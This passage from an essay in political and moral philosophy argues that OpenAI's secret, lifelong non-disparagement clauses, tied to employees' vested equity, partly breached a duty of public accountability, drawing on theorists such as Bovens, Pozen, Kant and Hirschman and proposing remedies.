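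Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, is stricter about governments that justify secrecy as necessary. One of her examples is the Manhattan Project, which Altman had held up as a model for AI in 2015. She rejects the argument that its secrecy was legitimate because American democracy depended on the bomb. In her view, necessity can't give a government authority to override democratic principles, because nobody can write a rule in advance for which emergencies count, so each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard for justifying secrecy. When the British government blocked the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war as an "exceptional" case, the Information Commissioner pointed out that the most important minutes would always be exceptional.

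Mokrosinska may go too far, since courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable force" without those standards collapsing. But her worry applies well to a race, because if having a close rival is a reason to keep quiet, competitors will nearly always have that reason.

She does allow that people may later be glad a leader broke the rules. She calls such an act "vindicated", a term she borrows from the philosopher David Owen, and says this can only happen in retrospect. If vindication is the best OpenAI's leaders can hope for, someone has to be free to tell the public afterwards what they did, so that the public can judge it. OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism would have kept former employees from ever taking part in that judgement.

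### Whether a private company has this duty

Most theory about the duty of accountability concerns governments. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) bases citizens' right to official information partly on the fact that they delegate power to representatives, who must then report back. The public did not elect Altman, so it has a weaker claim to OpenAI's internal memos than to a ministry's.

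The same article also derives some of the government's authority to keep secrets from that relationship. OpenAI has no voters who authorised it to withhold information for their own good. It has a good claim to its trade secrets, because a company can own information in a way a government arguably can't, but it doesn't own a former researcher's opinion of its published safety reports.

Bovens writes that an agency's duty to account to the general public is usually moral, though its charter may make it formal. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary is someone who manages things for another's benefit, like a trustee, and normally has to tell the beneficiary how they are being managed. Ordinary people can't sue to enforce that sentence of the Charter, and American law leaves enforcing a charity's purpose mostly to state attorneys general. But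 OpenAI used the promise to win trust and recruit staff, so it has little reason to object when people hold it to that promise.

OpenAI's mission matters most in judging the earliest agreements, because in 2017 OpenAI was purely a charity with no investors' returns to protect. It was already asking people who left never to criticise it.

There are also reasons to think the duty doesn't depend on a charter. Zinkin (2016) argues that Kant's moral philosophy includes a general duty not to keep secret the principles we act on, which would apply to private people as well. Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1983) argues more narrowly that secrecy becomes harder to justify as the people keeping the secret gain power over others. By that reasoning, a non-disparagement agreement is harder to justify at OpenAI than at a bakery, because OpenAI was trying to build something that it thought might transform everyone's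 life.

"Humanity" is a poor forum, though, because it can't call anyone in for questioning. OpenAI's realistic forums were its board, Congress, the attorneys general and the press. The exit agreement let signers obey court orders and give information to government agencies, so OpenAI had not cut these forums off completely, which limits the charge against it. But officials had to know whom to ask and what to ask about, and they often learn that from the press. The agreement made no exception for statements to the press.

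### What makes an account worth having

OpenAI published a good deal about itself, including its Charter, blog posts and safety reports, and Altman testified before Congress. Bovens would not call publication alone accountability, because nobody has to respond to what is published or face consequences if it is wrong.

People ask better questions when they have some independent knowledge. Kwon replied that the promise of computing power had never been just for the superalignment team. A senator who knew only the company's announcements might have accepted this, but one who had also heard from the team's former members would have known to ask how much of it the team got.

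OpenAI's ban on former employees' criticism would have mattered less if the company had had strong outside assessors in 2023, or a board that it kept properly informed, because they could have challenged it instead. It had neither, if the directors who fired Altman were right about his candour. Plenty of outside scientists could judge part of the case for racing by arguing about whether AGI was close. But they couldn't see how OpenAI ran its safety tests or whether it kept its private promises, and those were the parts of its argument that set it apart from any other company in the race.

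The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why people who leave are so useful. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. A researcher's resignation is a much less clear signal than a shop's loss of a customer, because people also resign for money or to spend more time with their children, so someone has to say why the researcher left.

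Hirschman also noticed that people can leave an organisation and still be affected by what it does. A person who quits an arms programme still lives in the world with the arms. Similarly, a researcher who resigns from OpenAI because it is careless with AGI is still exposed to the danger, and has good reason to keep arguing from outside. OpenAI made people give up their voice as they left, when they no longer had a manager to please and could have used it most freely.

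Silencing critics can hurt the company too. Bovens values accountability partly because organisations learn from it. If OpenAI's leaders sincerely wanted to build AGI safely, they had their own reason to hear from people who thought they were failing.

It is harder to say how much criticism the non-disparagement agreements prevented. Barnes thought confidentiality agreements and informal pressure did more to keep people quiet, and most former employees said little even after OpenAI released them. This makes the harm smaller than the number of signers suggests. But OpenAI still breached its duty, just as a company that shreds its records does even if no auditor would have read them.

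### Keeping a secret and hiding that there is one

An employee who knows that her boss held a meeting about her performance, but not what anyone said, can ask about it or start looking for another job. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, she can do neither. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) takes this example from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who called the first kind of secret shallow and the second deep. Scheppele, writing about private contracts, thought deep secrets were presumptively unjust because they leave people unable to protect themselves.

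The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the idea to democracy. In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Thompson accepted that some policies would fail if officials revealed them. He proposed "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy", meaning that officials should admit they are keeping a secret and say why, so that citizens can debate whether they should. Thompson conceded that citizens might still learn too little to give valid approval. Mokrosinska objects that even if they learned enough, appealing to necessity couldn't make the secret legitimate, because there would still be no rule for what counts as necessary. Even Thompson's easier standard is a problem for OpenAI.

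Pozen measures the depth of a secret by how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. OpenAI's exit terms were a deeper secret than the number of people who knew about them suggests. Several hundred may have known, but nearly all of them had signed the papers or worked for the company. Outsiders had little more than rumours until about seven years after the first known agreements, when they learned the details.

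How deep the secret was also depends on how broadly one describes it. It is well known that technology companies make people sign agreements, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that it was demanding lifelong silence in return for equity people had already earned. The more specific description seems right, because a journalist would have needed that detail to interpret a former employee's "no comment".

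OpenAI could have announced that it asked all departing staff for a non-disparagement promise and still kept each person's terms private. It might say that it needed privacy to deal frankly with people who were leaving. Pozen answers officials who make a similar argument by saying that frank discussion requires people to hide what they said, not the fact that they were talking. The justices of the US Supreme Court, for example, seem able to discuss cases frankly even though everyone knows that they do so in private.

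Kant proposed a test for cases like this in 1795. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he thought that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. Most of his examples are plans that would fail if people knew about them. For example, a large state that meant to annex its small neighbours could not announce this, because they would unite against it.

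A well-known problem with the test is that its result depends on how specifically a plan is described, and almost any plan passes if its author describes it vaguely enough. If police announced the date of a raid on the mafia, the raid would fail, even though it isn't unjust. If they announced only that they sometimes raid criminals without warning, the raids would still work.

The philosopher David Luban suggested narrowing the test so that publicity defeating a plan is a sign of injustice only when people would have morally good reasons for the reaction that defeats it. The mafia, for example, has no good reason to escape arrest. Outsiders who learned of OpenAI's secrecy clause would stop treating former employees' silence as reassuring, and with good reason, because OpenAI had bought it. The clause may have been meant only to stop employees from comparing terms and bargaining for better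 ones. Publicity would defeat that aim too, and employees also have good reason to compare terms.

The ban on criticism does better on Kant's test. OpenAI could have announced it, and former employees would still have had to keep quiet. Even the threat to equity might pass if engineers had nowhere better to work. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could safely publish his threats. But he considered passing the test necessary for an action to be right, not sufficient, so a pass would not show that OpenAI acted rightly.

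The philosopher Henry Sidgwick took almost the opposite view. He thought that some actions might be right only if they stayed secret, and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret. A leader who believed that public alarm would let a reckless rival build AGI first could reason in the same way. The obvious objection is that people who reason like this leave nobody in a position to tell them they are wrong. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

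### What OpenAI could say in its defence

The people who signed were capable adults, many of them well paid and some with lawyers, and they got something in return. But it was mostly equity they had already earned, and many had a week to decide. More generous terms would address the employees' complaint but not the public's, because a researcher can sell their own right to criticise OpenAI but can't agree on everyone else's behalf to go without the information.

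Many companies use non-disparagement clauses, and Anthropic had used them too. This matters when judging motive, because a lawyer who copies a common term probably isn't trying to mislead the public about AGI. But if the clauses are common among companies that justify racing on the grounds that they are careful, then more of those companies have breached the duty. OpenAI's threat to vested equity was not common.

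As far as anyone knows, OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity. This matters to the people who would have lost their savings, but much less to the public, because OpenAI would also have had no need to take any equity if its threat had worked on everyone.

OpenAI already had confidentiality agreements to protect its technical secrets. The exit agreement added protection from bad publicity, which might drive away recruits and investors. This weakens the defense that competitors would have exploited the criticism, although openness can help the wrong people. The American Interest's *The Transparency Paradox* (2015) points out that transparency rules often let businesses find out what their rivals are doing.

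A believer in OpenAI's race reasoning could argue that criticism can also harm safety, because if it slows down the most careful developer, a less careful one may win. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that OpenAI is the most careful developer, which the critics might dispute. A company can't use that claim to justify silencing the people best able to test it. If the critics were wrong, OpenAI could have answered them, with far more money and publicity than they had.

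*Former employees are biased.* Some are, but a biased witness can still be informative. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that OpenAI has a serious safety problem. A former employee with a grudge would complain 60 percent of the time if there were a problem and 40 percent of the time if there weren't. Hearing the complaint should raise the estimate to:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60

If three such people complained independently, the probability of a problem should rise to about 77 percent. A calmer witness, who would complain 20 percent of the time if there were a problem and 2 percent if there weren't, would alone raise it to 91 percent. So bias is a good reason both to discount a person's testimony and to hear from more people. OpenAI's leaders, who had much more at stake than most of their critics, were free to speak throughout.

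The public mainly lacked evidence about whether OpenAI was as careful as its case for racing required, and the non-disparagement clause restricted people who had that evidence. Probably the best defence is that OpenAI's lawyers were being cautious and nobody was trying to hide the case for racing. OpenAI had published much of that case in its Charter, parts of the release look like leftovers from a template, and no document shows that anyone wrote the clause to keep the public from judging the race. If so, the leaders are less blameworthy, but the public was no better informed.

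OpenAI acted within days of Vox's report, and by Bovens' definition this was accountability, because a journalist asked questions, employees and the public passed judgement, and the company changed its conduct. But this could happen only after someone had got past the secrecy clause. By Kwon's own account, his team had noticed the equity provision about a month before the apology, and OpenAI released nobody from the agreements until the story was out.

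### From trade secrets to a hidden promise

The exit papers combined several restrictions, and they don't all deserve the same verdict.

Protecting technical secrets doesn't breach a duty of accountability. If OpenAI's models are as dangerous as its leaders say, a former employee who published the weights or a way past the security controls would endanger the people accountability is supposed to protect. But OpenAI defined proprietary information so broadly that the term covered much more than technology. The confidentiality terms are the easiest part of the paperwork to justify, but they may also have kept more from the public than the rest.

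Banning criticism is worse, because it applies to people who would reveal no secrets. Bok described whistleblowing as a mixture of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation, and she expected whistleblowers to check their facts and consider other channels before going public. Those demands are sensible for someone about to break a confidence, but they hardly apply to a former employee who compares two published documents and concludes that OpenAI is being careless. If the company had openly bought a year of such silence with severance pay, the breach would have been modest, because journalists could have taken the silence into account and waited for it to end.

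Because the ban was lifelong, former employees could not wait for it to expire before criticizing the company. Accountability is mostly about the past, and it can take years to understand whether a decision was reckless. OpenAI's founders wrote many of their most revealing emails seven or eight years before the public saw them. A company might want a cooling-off period after an angry resignation, but it is hard to think of a legitimate interest that would require someone who left a small charity in 2017 not to criticize it in 2057.

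The threat to earned pay made people more likely to accept the agreements. It also put the most pressure on those who knew the most. On the usual four-year schedule, someone who left after four years would have vested four times as much of their first grant as someone who left after one, and had probably seen much more of the company. The threat was surely the worst part for the employees. It was also a serious wrong against the public, because anyone who decided that the public ought to hear their criticism had to be willing to risk their family's savings.

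Hiding the agreement did the most damage to accountability. Outsiders who don't know about a ban on criticism are likely to take former employees' silence as reassurance, and they won't know to ask whether those employees are free to talk or to press the company to drop the ban. The secrecy clause also protected the agreement's other terms. Most of the terms lasted less than a week after a journalist published them.

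The agreements were a serious but partial breach of OpenAI's duty of accountability. Former employees remained free to talk to the authorities, OpenAI did not hide its basic reasons for racing to develop AI, and other pressures would have kept many former employees quiet anyway. But the agreements deprived the public of some of its best witnesses on whether OpenAI was careful enough to be trusted in that race, and led people to think that those witnesses had nothing to add.

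### How blame depends on what leaders knew

Bovens calls it "the problem of many hands" when so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders can't tell whom to blame. One solution is to hold the organisation as a whole responsible. On that approach, OpenAI breached its duty whether or not any executive had read the release, because the company wrote it, sent it out and benefited from it.

How much an individual leader is to blame depends heavily on what they knew. Any leader who knew about the whole arrangement and kept asking for the public's trust was deliberately avoiding accountability. Leaders who suspected it and chose not to ask are almost as much to blame. If Altman simply signed what his lawyers gave him, he was negligent, and the breach was more the company's than his.

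Even if Altman didn't know that OpenAI was threatening its own researchers' vested equity, he would have more to answer for than most careless executives. Part of his case for building AGI was that OpenAI would be unusually careful with a dangerous technology, and not knowing about the threats would be a reason to doubt how well he could supervise something harder. Bovens also describes a hierarchical approach, in which the person at the top answers to outsiders for everything done below. Altman accepted something like this when he said that he should have known.

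### What repair would require

OpenAI has already done much of what its former employees needed, and the remaining steps are fairly small. It could send everyone who ever signed an agreement, including those who left before 2019, a plain and binding waiver that also covers the secrecy clause. It could let people with mutual agreements choose whether to keep them. It could also promise in writing that, until its shares trade publicly, it will not exclude anyone from a tender offer for criticising the company.

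OpenAI still owes the public an explanation. It apologised and changed its terms, but it has never explained in detail who proposed the lifelong ban, who decided to tie it to vested equity, who approved the threat about tender offers, or what its lawyers told the executives. An independent reviewer could examine the files and publish the answers without revealing anything about how to build an AI model. OpenAI could also say how many people signed, which would let outsiders judge how much of former employees' past silence to disregard.

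Bovens notes that calling people to account in public can create an opportunity for "penitence, reparation and forgiveness". Altman's embarrassment in May 2024 seemed genuine, but nobody will say who made the decision, so it is difficult to forgive anyone for it.

Making OpenAI's current claims easier to dispute would also help. If the company still says it has to race because its rivals are close and less careful, it could publish its evidence for both points, name the findings that would make it slow down, and let its assessors and former staff comment without asking permission. Some of the evidence would have to stay confidential, but OpenAI could say which parts it was withholding and why.
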